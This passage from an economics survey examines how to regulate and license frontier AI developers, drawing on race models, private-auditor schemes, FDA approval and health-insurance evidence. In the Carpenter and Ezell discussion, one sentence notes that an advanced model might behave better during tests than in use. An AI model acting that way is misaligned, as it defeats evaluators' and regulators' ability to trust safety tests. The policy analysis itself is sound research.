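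Tsoy considers several policies. A minimum standard for the firms' finished systems has no effect below k_m. A standard above k_m makes the firms do more training, and the provider does at least as much as before. Audits of the provider's model can also raise safety and never lower it. Fines raise b, the cost that firms can avoid by training. Subsidies lower the price of data, and a subsidy to the provider would help with the problem of firms bargaining alone. Shifting existing liability from firms to the provider only raises the access fee to cover it. Strict standards can make firms give up AI or drive the provider out of the market.

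These results assume perfect enforcement, similar firms and an AI system that does not let one firm drive out its competitors. Tsoy also considers only non-catastrophic errors that more training data steadily reduces. The analysis therefore applies much better to bad legal advice than to help with a biological weapon, but catastrophic harms like the latter are the main reason people propose licensing frontier developers.

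### A weak standard that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring conclusion about minimum standards. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both of them. The two then agree how to split the revenue, the developer chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue grows with the safety of the final product, and each party's cost of improving safety rises with the square of the improvement.

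In the worked example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. Imposing a floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone lowers safety to 0.49, even though the unregulated product already exceeds that floor.

An equal split of revenue shows why. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the specialist adds 0.25, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. With a floor of 0.49, the developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to supply all of it. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter.

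Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists however the developer and the specialist divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. They also show that floors on both can help everybody. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist doubles safety and, with an equal split, raises each one's profit to 0.25. They would have liked to make that bargain without a regulator, but couldn't trust each other to keep it.

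Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modeling downstream competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain probably matters a great deal too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the split is already fixed when the developer chooses its safety level, so once the floor determines the final result, the developer earns no more revenue by doing extra work. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before bargaining, and its fee then recovers part of what it saves the firms. A gatekeeper that examines only finished applications should therefore worry more about backfiring if developers sell access on terms fixed long in advance.

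### Developers in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that neither supply-chain model includes, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

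If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that expression exceeds 1. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. With more rivals, a team therefore has less to lose from recklessness. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

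The result depends on the winner taking everything, on every safety precaution slowing a team down, and on what teams know about capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if all capabilities are public. A gatekeeper that publishes detailed results of capability tests could therefore make a race more dangerous. But when enmity is low, public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, so this is a weak argument for secrecy.

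Developers may restrain themselves if a disaster would destroy their own business. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-maximising firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable system gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Two equally advanced firms both pause if they are only slightly ahead of safety research, but race if they are far ahead. This may be because the model assumes that each further step beyond what is safe adds no more risk than the last, and possibly less. The firms consider only their own lost profits, so harm to outsiders would justify more caution than they show.

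### Paying private regulators

If self-restraint is not enough, a government can rely on authorised private evaluators, but it must give them a reason to test carefully. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a proposal under which AI companies must hire private regulators licensed by the state. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, good testing costs 1 unit more than poor testing and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor testing never catches one. Companies see how good their regulator is and then decide whether to develop AI safely or skip precautions to move faster. Over time, regulators and companies copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

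Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies behave well when they face a good regulator, who then catches nobody and loses 1. A poor regulator also catches nobody but loses nothing, so regulators learn to test poorly and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back if it missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator whose companies behave safely keeps the money and comes out 0.2 ahead, while a poor one loses it and ends with nothing. In general, the payment g has to satisfy

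g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

where r_l and r_h are the net profits of poor and good regulators before the payment, and p_l is the chance that a poor regulator catches an unsafe company. Here that means g must exceed 1.

The scheme depends heavily on the government finding out what private regulators missed, and the formula assumes it always does. If the government discovered only one failure in five, a poor regulator would usually keep its payment, and g would have to exceed 5 to make good testing worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need strong monitoring of its own, so it would still have to understand frontier systems itself.

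Bova and colleagues compare the scheme for private regulators with a government regulator that always tests well. The government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down in cases where society would prefer speed. Private regulators give up in many of those cases because they cannot deter the companies and so would often lose their payment. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because "society" in the basic model consists only of the AI companies. When the model includes harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology as soon as possible, regulation does much more good, and if the harm is large enough, Bova and colleagues no longer consider overregulation an important concern. The companies behave as before, because the payments do not make them bear any of this harm.

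### More developers or fewer?

The circle model with external harm and most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' race favour fewer developers. In the circle model, each additional developer adds its own harm without making the others more careless, whereas in the race, adding teams makes every team more careless. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that the industry's overall hazard at a given research effort does not depend on their number. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of resources devoted to research would lengthen it to 69 months. The safety audits in the White House accord would not slow the race, because a laboratory would still gain as much from speeding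 up.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five still raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. With μ = 5, where skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the same increase lowers it from 3% to 1.3%. To judge whether one more developer would raise the risk, a gatekeeper therefore needs to know how much speed developers can gain by neglecting safety, which none of these models measures.

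The number of providers matters least in Tsoy's model. If several compete and firms cannot easily switch between them, access fees fall but safety investment stays the same. Freely downloadable models are an exception, because firms that use them lose the benefit of the provider's extra safety training. As the number of downstream firms grows, each firm does less safety training, but the provider does more because its work benefits all of them at once. Total safety training per system therefore tends to fall at first and rise later.

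The evolutionary model in *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a later version of the private-regulator study, normally has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Reducing the auditors to about ten makes no difference, but reducing the AI companies to about ten weakens the benefit of paying auditors well. Frontier AI, with perhaps five to ten American developers, is already that concentrated. A gatekeeper that admitted only two might slow a race but also make private auditing less effective.

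Limiting the number of developers and requiring safeguards also burden different people. In the circle example, admitting only two developers without the safeguard and requiring the safeguard with open entry both reduce total losses from 65 to 25. With only two developers, buyers lose 62.5, developers make a profit of 48 and outsiders still suffer harm of 10.5. With the safeguard, buyers lose 25, developers break even and outsiders suffer no harm. A buyers' agent would rather have neither policy, but if the law required one, it would much prefer the safeguard, while the established developers would prefer the limit.

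## Why a licensing body may admit too few developers, or approve too easily

Unlike a sponsor that serves buyers, a licensing body might limit the number of developers as established developers would prefer. Economic theories of licensing usually predict too few sellers, the opposite of Che and Gale's result for buyer alliances. The same theories also suggest several ways a licensing body could approve products it should refuse.

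### Standards for buyers who cannot judge quality

The traditional argument for a minimum standard assumes that buyers cannot tell good products from bad. They will pay only for average quality, so sellers of better products leave for something more profitable, and the average falls. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, showed that quality tends to fall this way whenever sellers know more than buyers. He found that a minimum standard is generally not the ideal remedy but raises welfare in a number of cases. A profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

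A hypothetical market can produce both results. Ten sellers offer products of quality 1 to 10. Each can sell one unit or instead earn an amount equal to its product's quality elsewhere. Ten buyers want one unit each. The keenest will pay 2.1 per point of expected quality, the next 2.0, and so on down to 1.2. Buyers know only the average quality on sale. Profit is what sellers earn beyond what they could make elsewhere.

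| Minimum quality | Sellers who stay | Average quality | Price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 5 | 3 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 4 to 10 | 7 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 39.2 |
| 6 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 |

A standard of 4 shuts out three sellers and brings back five better ones. No other standard gives a larger total surplus. Sellers as a group would choose a standard of 6 because scarcity raises the price. That standard is too high, but it still leaves buyers better off than having no standard.

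All this depends on good sellers being able to earn more elsewhere. If no seller could earn anything elsewhere, all ten would stay in the market even without a standard, and buyers would gain 24.75. A standard of 4 would cut that gain to 14.7. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that the problem is general, but found that licensing is not always desirable if suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs (the earnings they give up by staying in the market). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes later research by the economist Jonathan Berk, who is more critical of standards. Berk argues that prices already fall when a market contains charlatans, and that forcing them out reduces competition and raises prices again.

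A frontier developer that has already trained its model has almost no alternative to selling it. It cannot get back the money it spent on training, so it will sell at any price above the cost of serving customers. Leland's argument has more force before training, when the developer can still invest in something else.

Certification, an alternative to licensing, lets buyers see which products meet a standard without banning the rest, so people who want something cheap can still buy it. The blog Healthcare Economist, in its summary of Leland's model, reports that he thought certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps. But certification does little for people who don't buy the product, because a dangerous system harms them just as much if it is uncertified. The case for licensing frontier AI therefore has to rest mainly on external harm, which Leland's argument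 about uninformed buyers does not cover.

Economists have long suspected that self-regulating professions restrict competition. According to an encyclopedia article on FindLaw, such professions can erect barriers to entry that raise prices and members' incomes, and can write standards that suit suppliers more than customers. The point about standards comes from Shaked and Sutton's *The self-regulating profession* (1981). Self-regulation can also help buyers. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, Gehrig and Jost (1995) find that when buyers discover a product's quality only through use, suppliers may do best by enforcing standards on one another. Their incentive is weaker when the group is large or monitoring members is expensive. There are few frontier developers, which strengthens the incentive, but checking one another's models would be expensive.

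If developers wrote their own standard for protecting third parties, it would raise their profits mainly by keeping rivals out, because customers won't pay extra to protect other people. Established developers would probably favour requirements that they already meet and that newcomers would find expensive, whether or not these prevent much harm.

### When to stop testing

A licensing body has to test a product to judge its quality, and it nearly always learns a little more from further testing. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models approval as a decision about when to stop waiting for information. His main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a prescription drug before a company can sell it.

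In the model, a product does harm at an unknown average rate μ. By time t the regulator has observed total harm of

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random noise and σ determines how large it is. The regulator begins with an estimate m, whose variance is s. After observing harm of x, its new estimate and its remaining uncertainty are

μ̂ = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²) and S = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Approval brings the regulator a political benefit A from people who want the product, but the harm that follows damages its reputation. If the regulator knew μ, it would approve whenever μ was below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Since it doesn't know μ, it waits for an estimate somewhat below δA, though the estimate can be closer to δA as S shrinks. Carpenter treats approval as irreversible because a recall only confirms that the agency made a bad decision. Some products never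 get approved, even though the regulator in the model cannot reject any.

A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why a regulator may do better to wait. Approving an AI system gives the regulator a benefit of 10, but if the system is dangerous the regulator also loses 30. Another month of testing would show whether the system is dangerous, but complaints about the delay would reduce the regulator's benefit by 1. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, approving now is worth 10 − 30p and waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 1. Approving now is better than refusing whenever p is below a third, but better than waiting only when p is below 5%.

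The regulator is right to wait if those numbers match society's gains and losses. But suppose society's loss from a month's delay is actually 5, because many people go without a useful system. Immediate approval is then best whenever p is below 25%. If few of those people know what they are missing, the regulator hears complaints worth only 1, and it will wait in many cases where it should approve.

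*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives an example of each kind of mistake. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist linked it to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. The paper's example of the opposite mistake is the late American approval of beta-blockers, a class of heart medicine. Deaths from the lack of a drug are much harder to count than deaths from taking one. One critic estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted the figure.

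Organised patients can draw attention to the harm caused by delay. AIDS protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while it was reviewing the drug ddI, and it approved the drug quickly. AI customers would be at least as able to complain, since businesses know which model they are waiting for, but most potential victims of a misused model don't know they are at risk. After a cyberattack, investigators may never learn which model the attackers used. If they don't, the regulator that approved it avoids embarrassment. Carpenter argues that regulators are too cautious because they expect to be blamed for harm. His argument is weaker for harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

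### The advantage of being familiar

In Carpenter's model, large firms do better even when the regulator doesn't want to favour them. Carpenter was mainly arguing against the economist George Stigler, who claimed that if a regulation benefits large firms, we should infer that they captured the regulator.

Part of a product's danger depends on the firm that makes it, and the regulator learns about this part from the firm's earlier products. This part has a variance of 1 across firms. By Carpenter's formula, four approved products reduce the regulator's uncertainty about a firm to a variance of one fifth. The regulator then has less to learn by waiting, so it approves the firm's next product sooner. If two products have identical test results and approval comes early enough, even a familiar firm with a somewhat worse safety record than average can win approval before a newcomer.

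The first drug for a disease is also easier to get approved, because most of the political pressure to approve a medicine comes from patients who have no treatment. If the first drug cures 60% of them, an equally good second drug can cure only 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of the original number. Even a drug that cures 90% would add only 36%, so the regulator is under less pressure to approve it than it was for the first. This advantage probably matters less for AI. Carpenter assumes that patients with an adequate drug stop pressing for another, but AI customers with a good model still want the next one. He also finds that the advantage shrinks when new products arrive quickly.

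Delay hurts small firms more even when the regulator treats all firms alike, since a start-up may run out of money while it waits. A licensing body could therefore entrench the leading AI developers even if none of them lobbied for it. Carpenter suggests distinguishing familiarity from capture by comparing firms with the same number of past submissions. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, that advantage should shrink or disappear in this comparison. Both explanations may be true, and political influence increases the advantage of being first.

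Carpenter assumed that products arrive at a steady rate whatever the regulator does. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm decides whether to submit its product, withdraw it or test it further. The firm knows slightly more than the regulator about the product's quality, but the regulator sees the results of up to two trials and has a higher standard than the firm. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products. However, it sometimes approves products just below its standard and rejects products just above it, because it cannot tell them apart.

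The effect of a firm's size on approval depends on how long the firm has tested its product. Large firms can test more cheaply, so a large firm with a doubtful product will often run another trial instead of submitting straight away. The regulator is therefore more willing to trust early submissions from large firms, and it wrongly approves more of them. After long testing the pattern reverses. A small firm that has paid for expensive trials seems confident in its product, and the regulator sometimes trusts it too much.

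FDA data support this theory's predictions about long testing. Among drugs that larger companies had developed for more than ten years, a substantial increase in a company's experience was associated with a 9 percentage point drop in the chance that another rich country later withdrew the drug. The evidence on short testing is weaker. Carpenter and Ting treated serious changes to a drug's label as signs of a mistake, and found the predicted effect clearly only in a sample of 18 drugs. An AI licensing body should still be wary of approving a familiar developer's model after a brief test, because their model predicts that regulators trust large firms too much in such cases.

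### How approval becomes too easy

Regulatory capture can make a licensing body too strict as well as too lax. Carpenter quotes the economist Kip Viscusi on an American workplace rule about cotton dust. Large firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they had complied, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. A captured AI regulator might approve established developers easily and enforce the same rules strictly against everyone else, leaving the market with too few developers and too little safety.

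An honest regulator may approve too easily because it depends on developers for information. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes several ways this can happen. The regulator may see only some of a developer's tests, or approve the original model and never see a modified version. It may not know that a laboratory or its models exist. Even if it sees every test, the tests may miss dangerous behaviour. Many developers are reluctant to share information about their models, and some of what a regulator would need, such as detailed records of internal tests, may not exist. By contrast, American bank regulators collect hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

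Fees give the assessed firm another source of influence. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA a fee with each application. By 2004 the fee had reached $573,500 for an application that needed analysis of clinical data. In return, the FDA agreed to hire 600 examiners and meet review deadlines. The fee was small next to the $10 million that the FDA estimated a company might earn from each extra month on the market. Carpenter and Ting expected faster reviews to reduce wrong approvals, because a firm's willingness to wait through a slow review can make its product look better than it is, but they found inconsistent support for this. Their results do not show that fees made the FDA careless, but they may not apply to licensing bodies that compete for fees, since drug companies cannot take their applications to a rival agency.

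Developers have more power over approval when they can choose among authorised private evaluators. Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes 20% of dangerous systems, and the evaluators' mistakes are independent. If a developer can try up to three and show the licensing body only a favourable result, a dangerous system is approved unless all three reject it. Its chance of approval rises from 20% with one evaluator to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, with three.

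| Rule | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20% | 90% |
| One pass from any of three evaluators | 49% | 99.9% |
| Three evaluators, all results reported, two passes required | 10% | 97% |

If one system in ten is dangerous, shopping among three evaluators raises the share of dangerous systems among those approved from 2.4% to 5.1%, even if every evaluator is honest and competent. If developers must report all three results and need two passes, the share falls to 1.2%, and fewer safe systems fail than with a single evaluator. Extra evaluators help, provided the developer cannot hide their verdicts. The benefit shrinks if the evaluators use similar tests and miss the same dangers.

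Competition for fees would worsen the problem of developers shopping for lenient evaluators, because an evaluator known for failing systems would lose customers. The refundable payments that Bova and colleagues recommend might discourage such shopping, or the licensing body could assign evaluators itself.

### Would drug-style approval fit frontier AI?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test a product and uses the results to decide what the firm may do next. The powers to require tests and to refuse approval reinforce each other, because firms test more carefully when a poor dossier can keep a product off the market. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for the next one. Carpenter and Ezell ask what made approval regulation possible in medicine and whether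 frontier AI has the same features. They take no position on whether it has been efficient for medicine.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can define | A molecule with a legal identity | A model that developers and users can keep changing |
| Identifiable firms | Companies that register their drugs and trials | Known developers, but many less visible companies that deploy their models |
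| Measurable risks | Mostly known side effects, studied in large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Registered trials that involve outside scientists | Tests whose details developers often keep private |
| Visible development and sale | Doctors, insurers and police make secret sales difficult | Large training runs may be detectable from their use of computing power |
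| A manageable number of firms | Few firms for each disease | Few firms at present, perhaps more if costs fall |

The product is hard to define, which would complicate licensing decisions as well as the wording of a law. Further training can change what a model does, and so can the software built around it. A licensing body would have to decide which changes need a new approval, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about the others. The FDA, by contrast, can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule.

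Carpenter and Ezell share Smith's worry that thieves could copy a model before its release, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused and harms nobody. Like Smith, they raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or data centres. Companies that deploy models may also need approval if they make important decisions about safeguards, though they often lack the expertise and inside information to test a model properly.

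Uncertainty about harm is probably the deepest problem. Drug regulators know, for instance, that many medicines damage the liver, and they have well-developed ways of measuring how often. AI evaluators may be able to identify a danger but not estimate its probability, and they may not think of some dangers at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also lead an advanced model to behave better during tests than in use. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell think a regulator should consider how people would respond to a danger, rather than impose the strictest possible rule just because somebody can imagine a terrible outcome.

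This uncertainty also undermines the case for waiting. Carpenter's regulator delays because its estimate gets steadily closer to the truth as evidence comes in. If testing cannot reveal the danger that matters, delay does just as much harm, but the regulator learns little from it.

AI harms may also spread across borders and far beyond the people who chose to use a product. Strict approval in one country gives limited protection if a developer can build the same system elsewhere, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicines. They don't assume countries will compete to offer the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once laxer than American, but it moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two.

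Carpenter and Ezell suspect, without proof, that approval works best in an industry with only a few firms, because the regulator can then see what each of them is doing. Frontier AI currently has only a few developers. But if each new developer makes the licensing body's job harder, the body has a reason to prefer a small industry even when another entrant would benefit everyone.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the two greatest obstacles are enforcement and the gap between AI evaluation and drug trials, which have large samples and well-defined risks. They do not consider either obstacle permanent. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved and crises created demand for stronger rules. Reporting requirements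 and incident databases could help AI regulators learn in a similar way. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval regulation for frontier AI, is more favourable to the idea but also recommends preparatory steps before any approval regime takes effect.

Regulators can afford to learn gradually when society can survive and study the harms. But the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. That is a reason to start with stricter rules, even though regulators don't yet know how to write them well.

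## Evidence from sponsors that choose health plans

Among sponsors that select competitors, economists have most closely studied those in American health insurance. The ideal test of Che and Gale's prediction would randomly vary how many insurers each sponsor admits. Without such an experiment, researchers use data to estimate how much people value each feature of a health plan, based on their actual choices, and how much each person costs to insure. They then simulate the same market with fewer insurers. The results also depend on assumptions about how insurers would behave in that market, which researchers cannot observe.

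### One insurer instead of several

*Public Procurement vs. Regulated Competition in Selection Markets* (Cuesta and Tebaldi, 2025) studies Covered California, a marketplace where individuals buy subsidised insurance. Between 2014 and 2017 it had 19 regions, with up to seven insurers competing in each. The marketplace acts as a sponsor. It standardises the plans and, according to *Understanding Medicaid Managed Care* (Shepard and Wallace, 2026), negotiates terms and decides which plans to offer.

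The data cover about 3.1 million enrollees. Cuesta and Tebaldi estimated what enrollees wanted by comparing people whose options differed for reasons unrelated to their tastes. For instance, subsidies and premiums depend on age and income, so two neighbours can face different prices for the same plan. A plan may also cover most of the doctors near one postcode and few near another. The average person would pay $70 a year for a plan that covered an extra five percentage points of the primary care doctors within 10 miles, and $45 a year to have the nearest covered hospital two miles closer. People at the 90th percentile value access to doctors and hospitals more than five times as much as the average person does.

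Many demand models give each person a random liking for every plan, so removing a plan always hurts somebody, even if a nearly identical one remains. Cuesta and Tebaldi left out this random term because it tends to exaggerate the harm from removing many plans.

The cost estimates rely on insurers' reported claims and the assumption that insurers were setting their most profitable prices. A person ten years older costs 73% more to insure. People who will pay more for a wide choice of doctors also cost more to insure, so an insurer that improves its network attracts expensive patients. Economists call this adverse selection, and it gives insurers a reason to offer worse plans than their customers would pay for.

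In the simulated auction, each insurer bids a price b and a level of quality, and receives the score

ψ × V − b

where V is what the insurer's plans would be worth to consumers if they were free, and ψ is the weight on quality. The insurer with the highest score becomes the only one in the region. It can then change its offer, provided the score stays at least as high as the runner-up's. If the winning bid scores 60 and the next one 50, the winner can raise its price by 10. Consumers either buy one of the winner's plans or go without insurance.

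When ψ is about 0.95, the value that is best for consumers, the average person gains about $250 a year, or 13% of the average premium. Consumers gain on average in 87% of the 76 markets, where each market is one region in one year. Government spending rises by less than $50 a person, leaving a net gain of about $200. The table breaks down the effect in dollars per person per year. The figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

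| Source of gain or loss | No weight on quality | Best weight on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Less choice | −520 | −490 |
| Change in quality | −260 | +70 |
| Lower average cost | +610 | +370 |
| Lower markups | +250 | +310 |
| Total | about +70 | about +250 |

Even when the auction gives quality the best weight, quality accounts for little of the gain. Winning insurers promise networks and brand quality about 10% better than before but deliver an improvement of only about 3%, since they only have to match the runner-up's score. If the auction ignores quality, insurers cut it to lower their bids, and consumers lose in nearly half of the markets. Too much weight on quality is also harmful because it raises costs and premiums. Healthier people then drop out, and the remaining customers cost even more to insure.

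Most of the $310 that consumers gain from lower markups is money that insurers lose. Without it, the other three effects add up to a loss of about $50, so a planner who also counted insurers' profits would find a much smaller gain, and might find none. However, Cuesta and Tebaldi left out any savings from having one insurer do what several did before. The average also does not show the losses of people whose plan no longer includes a network they valued highly.

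The gains shrink by a factor of five in markets with six or seven insurers. Hospitals might also demand more from an insurer that needs them to win the auction, and if costs rose by 20%, the average consumer would lose $84 a year and only 30% of markets would benefit. If weak enforcement let the winner score 20% below the runner-up, the gain would fall to $115, and at 50% below it would become a loss of $86.

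All these figures compare one insurer with however many the marketplace had. We cannot tell from them whether one is better than two, because Cuesta and Tebaldi did not simulate auctions with several winners. They also assumed that only the existing insurers would bid. In June 2026 slides with the same title, Cuesta and Tebaldi (2026) suggest that auctions are more suitable for a small fringe market, as a way to extend coverage at the margin.

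### Two insurers instead of three

A smaller cut in choice can help or hurt, depending on which insurer leaves. Ho and Lee (2013), in *Insurer Competition in Health Care Markets*, examined CalPERS, the programme for California's public employees, which Enthoven had praised in the 1990s. They used 2004 data to model households choosing among Blue Shield, Blue Cross and Kaiser, an insurer with its own hospitals. Insurers bargain with CalPERS over premiums and with hospitals over prices. Insurers' actual profit margins were less than half what the model predicts they would have been had insurers set premiums freely, so the bargaining over premiums has a large effect.

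Ho and Lee then simulated the removal of one insurer. The table gives the results from the November 2016 revision of their working paper, with dollar amounts per insured person per year.

| Effect | Without Kaiser | Without Blue Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Shield's premium | +16.6% | −3.4% |
| Other remaining insurer's premium | +14.4% | −1.4% |
| Hospital prices paid by Blue Shield | no clear change | −8.9% |
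| Consumers' gain or loss | −$190 | −$10 |
| Insurers' profits | +$550 | −$60 |
| Profits of hospitals outside Kaiser | +$210 | −$30 |

Kaiser had 39% of enrolment, and losing it would hurt nearly everyone except the remaining insurers and the hospitals they pay. The $190 figure understates the harm because employers pay 80% of premiums in the model. A single worker's Blue Shield premium would rise by about $630 a year, of which the employer would pay about $500.

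Blue Cross was smaller than its rivals and charged over 10% more. Its presence weakened CalPERS in talks with Blue Shield, because if those talks failed, some members would move to Blue Cross and CalPERS would have to pay a higher premium for them. Without Blue Cross, failed talks would cost CalPERS less, so it could bargain harder.

Hospital prices can fall for a similar reason. If Blue Shield drops a popular hospital, some of its members will switch to another insurer, and this threat lets the hospital charge more. The threat is weaker when members have fewer insurers to switch to. But when the remaining insurers can raise premiums, hospitals demand a share of the extra money. Without Kaiser, the two effects roughly cancel out for Blue Shield across the state, but its hospital prices rise by about 10% in some local markets and fall by about as much in others. The abstract of the final version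 (Ho and Lee 2017, Econometrica) also reports changes of up to 10% in each direction.

Dropping Blue Cross would save CalPERS about $100 a year on each single Blue Shield member and cost consumers about $10 each. CalPERS nevertheless kept the same insurers for several years before and after 2004. The saving doesn't clearly show excess entry, because much of it is income that insurers and hospitals would lose. It also depends on the sponsor's bargaining power. If insurers set premiums freely, removing Blue Cross would raise the others' premiums by 9% to 11% and cost consumers about $90 each.

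*Pricing and Welfare in Health Plan Choice* (Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney, 2008) provides evidence against reducing the choice to one insurer. The researchers studied small and medium-sized employers that offered plans from two insurers. One had a broad network of doctors but made patients pay more of each bill. The other charged patients little but restricted them to its own doctors, and it was much cheaper for people in poor health.

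Employers charged everyone in a firm the same price for a given plan, so some workers chose badly. A price gap large enough to move sick workers into the cheaper system would also discourage healthy workers who valued flexibility from choosing the more expensive one. Uniform pricing cost between $60 and $325 per enrollee a year, or 2% to 11% of the cost of coverage, compared with prices that varied with measurable health risk. Employers could recover about a quarter of that by changing workers' contributions within the law. Enthoven's rule that members should pay the full extra cost of a more expensive plan would bring only modest gains.

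Even so, Bundorf and colleagues found that offering both insurers was substantially better than offering only one. This is consistent with Cuesta and Tebaldi, who also found a large loss from reducing choice. Unlike Cuesta and Tebaldi, however, Bundorf and colleagues took the plans on offer as given, so their comparison leaves out any improvement an insurer might make to win an exclusive contract.

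### How state Medicaid agencies choose insurers

Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income Americans, has many sponsors that can turn insurers away. It covers 77 million people and costs about $900 billion a year. About 85% of members are in managed care, mostly through private insurers under contract to a state. Shepard and Wallace call the arrangement "procured competition". The state invites bids, scores them and chooses several winners, and members choose among those insurers. Members pay no premium, so insurers compete for them mainly through networks, customer service and how they manage care.

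States differ widely in how many insurers they admit. Oregon accepted 15 of 19 bidders in 2019, Nebraska three of five in 2022 and Florida five of eleven in 2024. A few states take any insurer that meets their conditions. California chose three of eight bidders in 2022 and added two more after appeals. A sponsor may therefore admit extra firms to avoid lawsuits rather than to benefit members.

California has also tried admitting insurers with little screening. In 1972 it encouraged rapid entry, and within a year 22 plans had enrolled more than 132,000 people. Some plans sent salespeople door to door in medical uniforms to threaten people with a loss of benefits. Auditors found that the plans had spent only 48% of the state's payments on health care. Lax screening and supervision caused these problems along with the number of plans, so we cannot infer from this episode how many well-run plans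 California should have had.

Price plays little part in how most states choose health plans. In 2014, 32 states set payment rates themselves and only six used competitive bidding. In 2015, Minnesota based 45% of each bidder's score on cost, and two newcomers with low bids won most of the contracts. Both soon reported large losses, one eventually left, and the state stopped scoring cost. A sponsor that rewards low bids may select the firms that most underestimated their costs.

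The evidence on which insurers to admit is better than the evidence on how many. When states assigned members to plans at random, insurers' costs for similar people differed by 25%, though members preferred the plans that spent more. In Medicare, private plans differ in their effect on mortality, but people give this little weight when choosing a plan. A sponsor that could identify the safer plans would have a good reason to screen plans before offering them.

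Most of the evidence on quality and cost compares private insurers with state-run coverage and does not address how many insurers to admit. In Louisiana, where some members were randomly assigned, private insurers spent 7% less on health care. But in the studies Shepard and Wallace review, switching to private insurers has not generally saved governments money. Some studies find higher mortality or worse birth outcomes, while others find no harm or better access. Shepard and Wallace leave open whether states should be more selective.

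### Too many firms and too much quality?

This only weakly supports Che and Gale on the number of firms. Neither simulation counts the fixed costs that a departing insurer would save, which are the source of the waste in the circle model. Cuesta and Tebaldi also find the largest gains where only two or three insurers compete, because market power is greatest there and consumers have the least choice to lose. If duplication were the main problem, the gains from removing insurers should be largest in crowded markets.

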